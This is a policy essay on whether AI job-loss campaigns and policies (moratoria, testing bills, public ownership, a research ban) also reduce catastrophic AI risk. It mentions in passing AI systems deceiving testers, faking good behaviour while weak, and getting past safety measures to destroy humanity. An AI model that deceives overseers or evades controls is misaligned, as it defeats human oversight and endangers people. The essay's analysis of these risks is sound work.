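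A ban on superintelligence is the most far-reaching of these proposals, but it would leave the most jobs exposed in the meantime. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, the ban would allow a system that did the work of every accountant, translator and support agent but was worse than people at much else. It would therefore do little for the first people AI displaces.

A ban on superintelligence would do more to prevent long-term job loss. As long as people remain better than machines at a fair number of things, someone who loses one kind of work has some chance of finding another. Without a ban, workers could reach Leicht's later phase, when they have too few fields to move to. Someone who fears that future, rather than losing their job soon, has a good reason to support a ban for the sake of jobs alone. So does anyone worried about gradual disempowerment.

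### When the charge of mismatch holds

Critics can object that campaigns using the job-loss frame raise fears about unemployment and then ask for laws about catastrophic risk. The objection holds for a given campaign if employers could still buy AI that does those jobs after the law passed.

Testing, incident reporting, published frameworks, and compute thresholds that only trigger these duties would not protect jobs. A campaigner who tells support staff that a law like SB 53 will save their jobs is wrong. Making these rules stricter wouldn't help, because an evaluator who tests more thoroughly for bioweapons risks will still approve the software that answers the phones.

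The charge also holds against a ban or a refused licence if existing models can already do the threatened job. Banning superintelligence would not restore the commissions an illustrator has already lost to image generators. The charge fails if today's models can't do the job, the next ones could, and the policy keeps those models away from employers. A long pause might protect the career of a student who will start work in 2030 better than a retraining scheme would. The same speech or petition could therefore be a fair offer to the student but not to the illustrator.

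A campaigner can also avoid the charge by not presenting the law as a remedy for job loss. They might cite layoffs to show how capable AI has become, then argue for safety testing because capable AI could be dangerous. This reasoning doesn't depend on the law saving jobs, but supporters may still think it will, which raises a question of honesty even if the logic is sound.

Refusing a licence, like the ban in the 2025 statement, might protect jobs only temporarily. If officials refuse a licence because a model might escape human control, they have to grant it once the developer has shown that the model won't. A researcher who fears extinction would welcome that result, but a worker who had supported licensing to keep her job would need another law to protect it.

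## Are there policies that would serve both aims?

A few policies could protect jobs and also make an AI catastrophe less likely, mainly by delaying more capable systems or by ensuring people can still do the work if someone has to switch a system off. Most measures designed for workers would not affect catastrophic risk. Several bills in Congress are presented as serving both aims, but how well they would work depends on details that rarely come up in speeches about them.

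### Measures designed for workers

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. Brakes slow automation to gain time. Steers encourage employers to use AI alongside their staff, and workers to choose occupations less exposed to AI. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm to people who lose work. Shifts change more basic arrangements, such as the length of the working week or who owns the wealth AI creates.

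The most common policy for slowing automation is a rule that a human must do or approve certain work. In 2025 Illinois banned using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. A politically mixed group of states has also followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgement when algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether an insurer pays for treatment. These laws save the jobs they cover, but Brookings points out that relatively few people have ever made such decisions.

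Human-in-the-loop rules could also slow gradual disempowerment, because they keep decisions with people. A law with both aims might start with power grids, hospitals and banks rather than therapists and lecturers, and require them to keep enough trained staff to run without AI. That would preserve some jobs and make an emergency shutdown more practical, since officials will hesitate to switch off a dangerous model if nobody can do its work. Employers would object to paying people to duplicate a machine's work, and regulators would need regular drills to check that the staff could still take over.

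Limits on automated management do less to protect jobs. California's SB 7, the "robot bosses" bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. A manager could still have decided to replace a whole department with AI. The bill had little to do with catastrophic risk, though it would have set a precedent that a person must be able to overrule a machine.

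A tax on automation could slow automation and raise money, which is how Bill Gates presented his "robot tax" nearly a decade ago. New York legislators have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers, or to withhold subsidies from them. The tax rate would have to be very high to change many companies' decisions. For the firm with 100 support staff, a 20% tax on its AI bill would take only $100,000 of the $4.5 million it could save each year by replacing them.

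Such a tax might leave AI companies with a little less money for training larger models. But a tax on customers' use wouldn't apply to a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. It would also give the government a reason to want more AI use, which is how Drago and Laine's intelligence curse begins.

Laws that make employers disclose AI layoffs would produce better figures than Challenger's count, if employers answered honestly. Retraining, which legislators in New Jersey want to make a right, would help some people find new work. So might wage insurance, which Anthropic has proposed and which typically tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. None of these policies would change what AI laboratories build or how carefully they test it.

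### The data-centre moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March, would halt work on AI data centres across the country, including half-built sites and upgrades to existing ones. The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it leaves undefined. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each, so a company couldn't avoid the halt by saying that its new building was for something else.

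Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release to ensure they don't threaten working families' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The laws would also have to include policies to prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres would have to create union jobs, win local consent, and avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

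The bill includes both aims, but it gives more space to jobs in explaining the need for a moratorium. Six of the ten warnings in its first finding are about work. Only one, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", is mainly about extinction.

The moratorium would put pressure on AI companies. They can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under a moratorium they would need a new law first, so they would have a reason to lobby for one. They could just as easily lobby for repeal. No Congress can bind the next, so a later majority could deal with electricity bills and end the moratorium without addressing job loss or the risk to humanity.

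Some supporters of moratoriums already ask for less. Senator Raphael Warnock's proposal for Georgia would exempt projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, pollute or depend on secret deals, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A data centre could meet all those conditions and still train a model that escaped human control. Even *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, summarises the safety condition with the phrase "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate bill has "the future of humanity".

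Construction workers would start losing work as soon as the freeze began. While it lasted, AI companies would have to divide a fixed amount of computing power between their customers and their own research. If they served fewer customers, the price of AI would rise and some employers would keep their staff, but the companies could keep training more dangerous models. If they put customers first, training would slow while automation continued. In either case, the freeze would weaken each year as better methods let the same data centres do more.

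The approval law meant to end the moratorium could do more for both aims, but only if officials refused some products. Like any release licence, it wouldn't cover models still inside a laboratory.

The bill tries to keep computing from moving abroad by banning exports of chips and servers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify, since even the EU doesn't require government approval before a model's release. American companies could still rent computing time in existing foreign data centres, because the bill restricts only shipments of hardware. Chinese companies could keep building with Chinese chips. The export ban would block most of the easy ways to move computing abroad, but it would also cut off American chipmakers' foreign customers just as they lost new data centres at home.

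Matt Hasan, an economist who advises on AI, told Newsweek that a nationwide moratorium would be "a blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem. He would rather make developers pay for the power plants and transmission lines they need. That would address most complaints about electricity bills, but it wouldn't protect anyone from job loss or catastrophe.

The bill looked "unlikely to advance" in either chamber when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced it, the Associated Press wrote in PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers. On 17 November a group of current and newly elected House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called for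 his own moratorium the week before. But the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that addresses both catastrophic AI risk and harm to labor markets. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and estimate how likely each is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The definition covers loss of control, use as a weapon, deception by the AI, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

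Because of the "and", a developer's lawyer could argue that the clause applies only if an AI system damages all three. Mass displacement is also hard to call an "incident", since it may consist of thousands of employers each deciding not to hire.

More importantly, the bill doesn't let officials block the release of a system that does badly in the tests. A developer has to take part and hand over what officials request, which may include the model itself and its training data. It may then release the system, even if it could replace half the country's accountants or tried to deceive its testers. A developer that refuses can't legally release its system and faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a developer with $10 billion in revenue could afford.

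The bill would improve safety mainly by giving officials information. Developers' duties would begin when they take steps to start a training run, so officials could examine a dangerous model before any customer had it. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. Its options for superintelligence would include "potential nationalization".

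The same tests could help workers if officials measured which paid tasks a new system could do and at what cost. A labour department with those results might foresee job losses among bookkeepers a year or two before they appeared in the employment figures, though it would still need other laws to respond.

The bill provides no new money for all this testing, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out. The *Review* also calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", arguing that a duty to provide information, backed by such fines, would grow into active regulation. For a safety campaigner, that growth would be a reason to support the bill. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action since. Hawley has remained interested in the subject and opened an investigation into OpenAI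 after the Hugging Face hack. Like the moratorium, his bill has to start again in January.

### A pause on more capable models

The data-centre bill would pause construction but let companies keep developing AI in their existing data centres, although Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. To stop development itself, a government would have to restrict training, as the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter proposed. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all the leading developers, with governments stepping in if companies wouldn't agree.

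A pause of this kind would reduce catastrophic risk more directly than any other policy here, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. It would protect only the jobs that today's models can't already do.

The usual objection to a pause is that other companies and countries would carry on. The moratorium bill's findings quote two heads of AI companies on this point. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. Verification therefore matters to both campaigners and workers, because a company that trained a model in secret could end both the extra time and the job protection that a pause provides. Of the bills before Congress, Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence comes closest to a pause, and it hasn't passed.

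### Public ownership of AI companies

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax, in stock, into a national fund. According to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, the tax would apply to firms with more than $200 million in gross receipts that provide AI services, run AI data centres or make advanced robots.

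The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. But $1,000 would replace only about 2% of a lost $50,000 salary. If dividends from the companies didn't cover the payments, the fund might have to sell shares, and it would lose the votes attached to them.

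The votes matter more for catastrophic risk. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the votes to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he also proposed giving the government equal representation on each company's board. With half the votes, the commission could probably stop a company from releasing a model or starting a dangerous training run. It could also stop mass layoffs at the AI companies, but not at the thousands of firms that buy their products.

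The commission might not use these powers. A delay that cut the fund's value by a fifth would take about $200 off everyone's yearly payment. Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would acquire "incentives to make sure they never fail". People who depended on the fund because they had lost their jobs might be the most reluctant to slow the industry. A president who wanted faster AI development could also nominate commissioners who agreed.

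Public ownership would still help with one catastrophic risk, the extreme concentration of power that Davidson fears, because it would spread wealth and formal control more widely. It would do nothing by itself to align an AI system. Critics quoted in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) expect it to put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad.

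AI companies have suggested milder versions of Sanders's plan. Brookings reports that an OpenAI white paper described a fund to give the public a stake, without endorsing specific proposals, and that Anthropic has proposed capital accounts for every American. Trump has also taken government stakes in companies such as Intel, and Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, sees potential common ground between Trump and Sanders. A compromise that gave the public shares without votes would distribute the money but drop the voting power, which is the only part of Sanders's plan that could slow AI development. His bill had not passed by late 2026.

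| Policy | Effect on jobs | Effect on catastrophic risk | Main objection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI layoffs | Better figures, few jobs saved | None | Employers can give another reason | Federal and state bills |
| Human-in-the-loop rules | Protect the jobs they name | Could slow gradual disempowerment | Slow and costly | Law in several states |
| Limits on automated management | Fairer dismissals, not fewer | Very small | Don't stop replacement | SB 7 vetoed in 2025 |
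| Automation tax | Small unless the rate is very high | Small | Government comes to need AI revenue | Bills in New York |
| Retraining | Helps people after displacement | None | Doesn't create jobs | Bills in New Jersey |
| Data-centre moratorium | Dearer AI might save some; construction jobs lost | Slows training; could lead to approval before release | Blunt, costly | New push after the midterms |
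| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Early warning at most | Testing, with no power to refuse | No funding | No action listed since it went to committee |
| Pause on more capable models | Protects jobs only future models could do | Most direct reduction | Others may not pause | No federal law |
| Public ownership | About $1,000 a year each | Power to block, but a reason not to | Public comes to depend on AI profits | Introduced, not passed |

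### Do laws about jobs build safety institutions?

A policy that does nothing about catastrophic risk today might still create an office that could address it later. Trippenbach and colleagues rest much of their case for everyday messages on this possibility. They argue that public anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability, and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later use against larger dangers too. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into environmental policy, though they call the comparison "a heuristic, not a prediction".

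The example of a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide works because the chatbot is a faulty product, and lawmakers respond to faulty products by asking who tested them and who is liable. An AI system that replaces a bookkeeper is working as intended, so lawmakers ask instead how many people have lost work and what the state should do for them. Those questions lead towards statistics offices, training schemes and benefits.

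Recent proposals mostly follow this pattern. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* includes a workforce research hub, better labour-market data, disclosures in layoff notices, employment forecasts and a forecasting prize. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act has similar provisions, according to AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025*. None of these provisions would employ anyone to check whether a model can escape human control. The Great American AI Act would also override state AI laws, so concern about jobs could help pass a bill that weakened existing safety rules.

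New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, assigned AI safety and job loss to different bodies. She gave the detailed rules for frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services. For jobs, she announced a FutureWorks Commission of business leaders, labour leaders and policy experts, who will recommend ways to protect workers' economic security. An expert on wages may be well suited to that commission without knowing how to test a model for deception.

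When Americans lost jobs to imports, Congress created trade adjustment assistance, which paid for retraining and income support but did not restrict imports. Decades later, anger over lost factories helped bring back tariffs. Job loss can therefore eventually lead to restrictions on its cause, but they may come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Two bills are exceptions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the same testers assess labour-market effects and loss of control, and the moratorium bill calls for approval before release as well as protection from job displacement. But the drafters of both bills deliberately combined job concerns with catastrophic risk. This fits a warning by Trippenbach and colleagues that any spillover depends on campaigners and policymakers linking everyday harms to broader rules, and that campaigns could otherwise stop at shallow or symbolic measures. The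 bills don't show that anger about jobs alone would produce a testing agency.

### Politics ahead of policy

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs: Politics without Policy*, argues that people angry about job loss don't yet have many good policies to support. His test is whether a mainstream politician would feel good about introducing the idea as a draft bill tomorrow, and he thinks the familiar ideas fail it. A basic income wouldn't restore people's political leverage, and most Americans opposed it in 2020. Giving everyone a share of computing power might be a more durable solution, but few voters would see any use for one. Barriers to using AI might please unions, but he expects economies that rely on such barriers to fall behind.

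Leicht expects politicians to adapt policies they already like if experts have nothing better to offer. Someone close to the unions might copy the limits on port automation, and someone who favours tariffs might recommend more of them. Experts on frontier AI, including safety groups, would then lose their place in the discussion.

Leicht wrote before the rush of proposals in 2026, and Sanders clearly liked the ideas of a moratorium and a wealth fund enough to introduce both. But Brookings calls the current collection of proposals "a soup, not a plan", and the most ambitious bills still have no realistic way past a presidential veto. The moratorium also looks a little like what Leicht feared, since much of its support comes from an existing fight over electricity and water.

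Leicht admits that he has no complete answer either. He suggests combining measures, such as temporary barriers to automation and funding for AI that assists people, so that this kind of AI can be developed while the barriers are in place. He would also support industries that can take on displaced workers.

Leicht's most useful idea for serving both aims is to favour AI that augments workers over agents that act alone for long periods. An AI system that needs a person's approval before it spends money or changes another computer system leaves that person with a job to do and has fewer chances to cause harm unnoticed. Requiring this approval inside laboratories too would cover models that no customer has bought. But companies are competing to sell autonomy. Leicht warns that once the economy depends on agents, changing course will be much harder, so such a requirement becomes less likely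 as more firms hand work to them.

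## Could mass unemployment lead to a ban on advanced AI?

Mass unemployment could create strong pressure to restrict AI, but it probably wouldn't produce a lasting ban on developing more powerful systems. Workers who resisted machines in the past sometimes won better pay or a delay, but Californian farmworkers who asked in the 1970s for a halt to research didn't get one.

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) make the best case that mass unemployment could lead to a ban on advanced AI. They were answering three other philosophers, who had hoped that accidents would lead to one.

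### Accidents as warning shots

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One of their four answers is a "cultural plateau", in which humanity bans research that would make AI more capable. They want a ban that could protect people for thousands of years, and they see three obstacles. People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, governments and companies want its benefits, and anyone who stops alone leaves rivals to carry on.

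An accident could help people agree about the danger and give rival governments something obvious to ban together, such as the capability that caused it. The accident would have to be large, clearly the work of an AI system, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could fix. Larger accidents would be more persuasive, but they are less likely, and a large enough one might kill everyone who could pass a ban. The philosophers' precedents are mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars keep getting bigger even though crashes kill over a million people a year.

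Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing accidents may therefore remove a reason to halt development. They suggest putting effort into "accident leveraging", which means using an accident or near miss to win a ban. They add that people who take this idea seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

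Sterri and Skjelbred like the idea of using AI's harms to build support for a ban, but they doubt that accidents are the right harm to use. A company can call a small accident a glitch and fix it, while a near-fatal one might come too late. There may also be no warning at all if a dangerous system fakes good behavior while it is weak.

Their last worry looks weaker since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which alarmed people without killing anyone. But the break-in hasn't led to a ban on advanced AI.

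### From layoffs to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use mass job loss, which is harder to dismiss as a glitch. Their argument needs five premises:

1. AI displaces workers rapidly in many sectors, or gives them good reason to expect it.
2. These workers see themselves as victims of the same shock and get angry together.
3. Labour movements coordinate across borders and make governments sign and enforce a global ban.
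4. They demand a freeze on research into more capable AI, as well as limits on its use at work.
5. The freeze comes before AI can threaten humanity, so it also protects people from extinction.

Under this plan, a union member who dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI could still help prevent it. Sterri and Skjelbred also hope for support from employers' organisations and small businesses if rapid automation threatens them with heavy losses.

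Sterri and Skjelbred think speed matters because slow displacement gives everyone time to adjust. Some displaced workers find new kinds of work, and governments can placate the rest with gradual concessions. A person who loses her job in a slow decline may also blame herself for not learning new skills. In a sudden shock, many people need new work or retraining at once, and some may not bother to retrain if they expect AI to take the next job too. Sterri and Skjelbred call this "anticipatory helplessness". It seems an odd basis for a mass movement, since people who think retraining is pointless may also think protesting is pointless.

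### Why they consider speeding up automation

If only a shock can bring about a ban, then anything that softens the shock makes a ban less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." In the short run, they say, this might mean supporting policies that speed up automation and opposing those that slow it or reduce the harm, such as a universal basic income and similar payments, laws that protect workers, and taxes on the use of AI.

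An alternative is to slow automation by banning the deployment of AI. Some doubt that anyone could win such a ban before workers felt threatened, and expect that it wouldn't last. Investors could keep funding stronger models while they lobbied to lift the ban. Once it ended, companies would release those models all at once, without the gradual testing that comes from real use, and the job losses would be far more sudden.

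This is a good reason for a safety campaigner to prefer a ban on research to a ban on deployment. It's less clear that workers would agree, because either ban would keep new models out of their workplaces while it lasted. A union might come to support a research ban if it saw laboratories accumulating better models and was planning well beyond its next contract.

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that letting automation proceed is dangerous, because mass unemployment could increase misuse of AI, bring authoritarians to power and raise the risk of war. Campaigners would need enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos. Sterri and Skjelbred think this balance may not be hard to find for now, because businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

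Sterri and Skjelbred also see a credibility problem. A movement can't easily lead workers against automation if it has done nothing to prevent it. They suggest that the AI safety community would have to divide the work, with accelerationists provoking a backlash while coalition builders organised the people hurt by automation. If this became known, the plan would be self-defeating. They leave open whether anyone could keep it secret, which is harder now that they have described it in a philosophy journal.

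Keeping the plan secret would be hard. For simplicity, the argument treats the safety community almost as a single agent whose members all follow the plan. In reality, the community includes rival organisations that disagree about strategy, and a single leaked email could ruin the coalition builders' reputation with the unions.

Even without a leak, campaigners who lobbied against benefits for displaced workers would be opposing the allies they needed. The AFL-CIO wants a stronger safety net. IPPR, a British think tank, wants ministers to make employers consult their staff about AI, and wants "portable benefits" that people keep as they move between jobs. By Sterri and Skjelbred's reasoning, such policies could prevent the backlash, but a union would be unlikely to join forces with people who had tried to block these measures.

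### Would the backlash come in time?

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI could become dangerous long before employers have adopted enough of it to provoke a revolt, because automation faces many barriers and the development of capable models faces fewer. They reply that these models require enormous investment, and that investors want evidence of future profits. Companies therefore have to keep releasing products, which might lead to rapid automation before any model could threaten humanity.

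The reply shows that AI companies have to sell something, but not that their products must put millions of people out of work. A company can earn money from subscriptions or from tools that programmers use in their existing jobs, and investors will sometimes wait years for a profit.

Sterri and Skjelbred's point about slow adoption also weakens their argument. They believe current models could already replace people in large parts of office work, yet businesses have been slow to use them that way. If that continues, models could become far more dangerous while unemployment stays low. American unemployment was still only 4% four months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

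Their better answer is that the expectation of job loss could be enough. Fear can spread faster than layoffs, and most Americans already worry about AI and jobs. But the experiments so far don't show that this worry makes people more willing even to sign a petition, and a global research ban would take much more than that.

Even if the ban came in time and lasted for decades, Sterri and Skjelbred see a danger that workers would turn against alignment research too, since it could lead to the systems they feared. In their best case, labour movements would allow alignment research to continue until it was safe to lift the ban. They suggest that AI might by then pose no threat of mass unemployment either, but that seems optimistic. A perfectly aligned system could still do an accountant's job, so the workers who had won the ban might fight to keep it when safety researchers wanted it to end.

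### What the Luddites won

Sterri and Skjelbred cite the Luddites as an example of the anger that displacement can cause. These English textile workers broke machines between 1811 and 1817, but many of them weren't trying to get rid of the technology.

Their main target in Nottinghamshire was the wide knitting frame. Knitters had long used these frames to make pantaloons without any dispute, but they objected when hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, began using them for cheap stockings cut from flat cloth (Randall, *Engines of Mischief*, 2006). The knitters wanted properly made goods and the old rates of pay.

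Violence worked at first. On 11 March 1811 a crowd broke fifty knitting frames in the village of Arnold, and fifteen days later a meeting of hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings. That agreement seems to have held through the summer, then collapsed as trade got worse. The attacks resumed, and early in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The knitters then asked Parliament to regulate their trade, but in July the House of Lords rejected a weakened version of their bill.

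Yorkshire's croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, wanted machines removed because the shearing frame would have destroyed their trade. The law had once protected them from another machine, the gig mill, which Binfield says in *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) had been illegal since the reign of Edward VI, who died in 1553. The ban lasted more than 250 years, but the croppers lost it when they most needed it. Parliament repealed the old legislation in 1809, as Randall recounts, and mill owners took this as permission to press ahead with machinery.

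The state responded brutally to the Luddites. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813. Binfield attributes the end of the movement to troops and spies, cheaper food, the lifting of wartime trade restrictions, and "some wage and usage concessions". The Luddites made demands about pay, product quality and the use of particular machines, but they did not demand that people stop inventing better ones.

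### Farmworkers against research

Californian farmworkers came much closer to the demand that Sterri and Skjelbred have in mind. The University of California was helping to develop machines to harvest tomatoes and other crops. At a hearing on the university's budget, Michael Linfield of the United Farm Workers union asked state legislators for a moratorium on research that displaced workers, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*. He called it "inconceivable" that the state was spending taxpayers' money "to put more people out of work".

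The public paid for the research that the farmworkers opposed, which gave them an advantage that opponents of AI mostly lack. The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* reported that the state's general fund supplied 69.5% of the university's funding for mechanisation research in 1975–76, while agricultural companies supplied only 6.5%. Legislators could have stopped much of the work by cutting the state's funding. AI companies use investors' money, so stopping them would take a law.

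Fifteen farmworkers and a campaign group, the California Agrarian Action Project, sued the University of California in 1979. They argued that its emphasis on labour-saving machinery put farmworkers out of work and did nothing for small growers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. In 1987 a court ordered the university to change its research. The newspaper quoted an objection that with this kind of interference "research becomes politicized". AI companies would probably make the same objection.

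The victory didn't last. The public radio station CapRadio reported that the university won the case after ten years and that farm jobs in California kept shrinking. Still, the case shows that workers can see a research programme as the source of future layoffs and try to stop it. That makes Sterri and Skjelbred's fourth premise more believable, even though the farmworkers challenged one public university and not a worldwide industry.

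In a published reply to Sterri and Skjelbred, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. Such unrest usually delays automation temporarily. They give one partial exception, a New Jersey law that still stops drivers from pumping their own petrol, which they attribute to worries about automation. But the law only restricts how people use the pumps, so engineers can keep improving them.

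### Would workers act together?

The best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from the Captain Swing riots. On 28 August 1830, 400 farm labourers in Kent destroyed their landlord's threshing machine, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across England over two years. *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (Wyler, 2026) describes a study by the economic historian Joachim Voth and Bruno Caprettini, which found that parishes that adopted threshing machines early were much more likely to have riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

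This supports Sterri and Skjelbred's point that cushioning people against automation reduces unrest. Voth, however, doubts that AI will provoke a similar revolt. The labourers of 1830 had the same skills, employers and grievances as people in the next parish, but he suggests that an office worker at the insurer Swiss Re has little in common with a skilled programmer who can retrain.

Neighbours can make up for some of these differences. Randall found that whole communities took the Luddites' side. Neither of the two men fatally wounded in an attack on Rawfolds mill in Yorkshire worked in the wool trade, but they lived among people who did. A translator in Leeds and an accountant in Ohio may never meet anyone else who has lost work to the same model.

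A broad enough shock might give workers in different occupations a common grievance. But to replace people in many occupations at about the same time, AI would need the kind of general ability that could also make it dangerous. A freeze would therefore be more likely to come too late if it depended on job losses broad enough to unite workers.

Getting other countries to join a ban is a bigger problem. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate internationally better than safety organisations run by a small elite, but they give no example of unions winning a global ban on anything. Cappelen and colleagues point out that unhappy American workers have little influence on Chinese AI policy. China also has no independent unions that could demand a ban. Any country that refused to join could expect faster economic growth, which would tempt others to leave.

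Politicians with similar aims may want different campaigns in different countries. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) urges British politicians to take public worries about AI as seriously as some Americans do, but warns that "we can't export the US approach" of treating AI as a harm to resist.

A national ban could still be worth having, and it is a more realistic hope than a worldwide freeze enforced by organised labour. Many leading AI companies are American, so a halt in the United States alone would gain some time. Sterri and Skjelbred count even temporary moratoria as bans.

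Speeding up automation could make a ban on advanced AI harder to achieve. Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", because the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up. A freeze on new models would disrupt employers less than losing the models they already use. But companies that had replaced their staff with AI would want better models, so they would have more reason to lobby against a freeze than they do now.

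Faster automation could also increase the risk of extinction overall. Suppose that risk is 10% without a ban and 2% with one, and that speeding up automation makes a ban 5 percentage points more likely. The reduction in risk would be

0.05 × (10 − 2) = 0.4 percentage points.

If the extra unrest and faster AI development added more than 0.4 points, the plan would make extinction more likely. Nobody knows the real figures, but a small increase in danger could easily cancel out the benefit of a slightly better chance of a ban.

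### Is it permissible to let workers suffer for a ban?

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "at the very least, ethically dubious", but they think it's easier to defend than exploiting accidents. Business ethics generally allows a firm to replace workers with machines if this is profitable and the workers get proper notice. Automation has also made people much richer since the Industrial Revolution. They say that allowing accidents in order to frighten the public is closer to terrorism.

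Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents. They also deny that their strategy allows accidents in the morally relevant sense. In their view, someone allows a harm in that sense when she knows she could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect her to help. Their strategy is to put more effort into what happens after an accident.

The same distinction applies to job loss. Suppose a bank replaces its clerks with software, and a campaigner who had no part in the decision helps the clerks organise against AI. She hasn't wronged them. If she had lobbied against their unemployment benefits to keep them angry, she would have made them worse off on purpose.

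The argument from business ethics doesn't excuse the campaigner's plan. A bank automates to make clerical work cheaper and loses nothing if the clerks find better jobs the next day, but her plan depends on workers not finding them. Many moral philosophers think it is harder to justify harming people as a means to an end than as a side effect, and here the workers' suffering is the means. The long-run benefits of automation are also a weak excuse, since she opposes sharing them now and hopes to stop further progress later.

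Many people would accept some unemployment if it were sure to prevent human extinction, but the plan would harm workers first, and the ban might never follow. Sterri and Skjelbred criticise exploiting accidents on the same grounds, because it risks serious harm for a goal "that may or may not come about". They take the aim of avoiding an existential catastrophe as given and don't claim to have settled the wider moral question.

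Campaigners could prepare for mass unemployment without trying to bring it about. They could support benefits and retraining now, build ties with unions, and have a bill to restrict AI research ready in case public anger suddenly made it possible to pass. If Sterri and Skjelbred are right about pain and protest, helping workers would reduce the anger the movement could draw on. But campaigners wouldn't have to hide what they were doing, and if the layoffs came, they could ask laid-off workers for support without having helped cause the job losses.

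## What are the risks of leading with jobs, and is it honest?

Leading with jobs is honest if the speaker believes the warning, says before asking for support that catastrophe is their main worry, and doesn't present a safety law as job protection. The political risks are harder to avoid. A campaign that grows by talking about jobs may end up with members and demands that have little to do with catastrophe. Anton Leicht has been warning safety campaigners about this kind of risk since 2025.

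### Three possible alliances

In early 2025, soon after OpenAI released its first AI agents, Leicht predicted in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that jobs could come to dominate the politics of AI. People notice when they or their neighbours lose work, they vote on it, and every major party knows how to campaign on it. He expected it to be hard to get press coverage or politicians' time for other subjects, including safety. He described three options for safety campaigners, each with a drawback.

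AI safety advocates could side with the workers AI threatens, as supporters of SB 1047 did when they sought help from SAG-AFTRA. This suits campaigners who want to slow AI development. If a backlash against AI brought a new government to power, its platform might already include safety policies. But the technology investors and officials around Trump would be less willing to listen to people who had joined their opponents.

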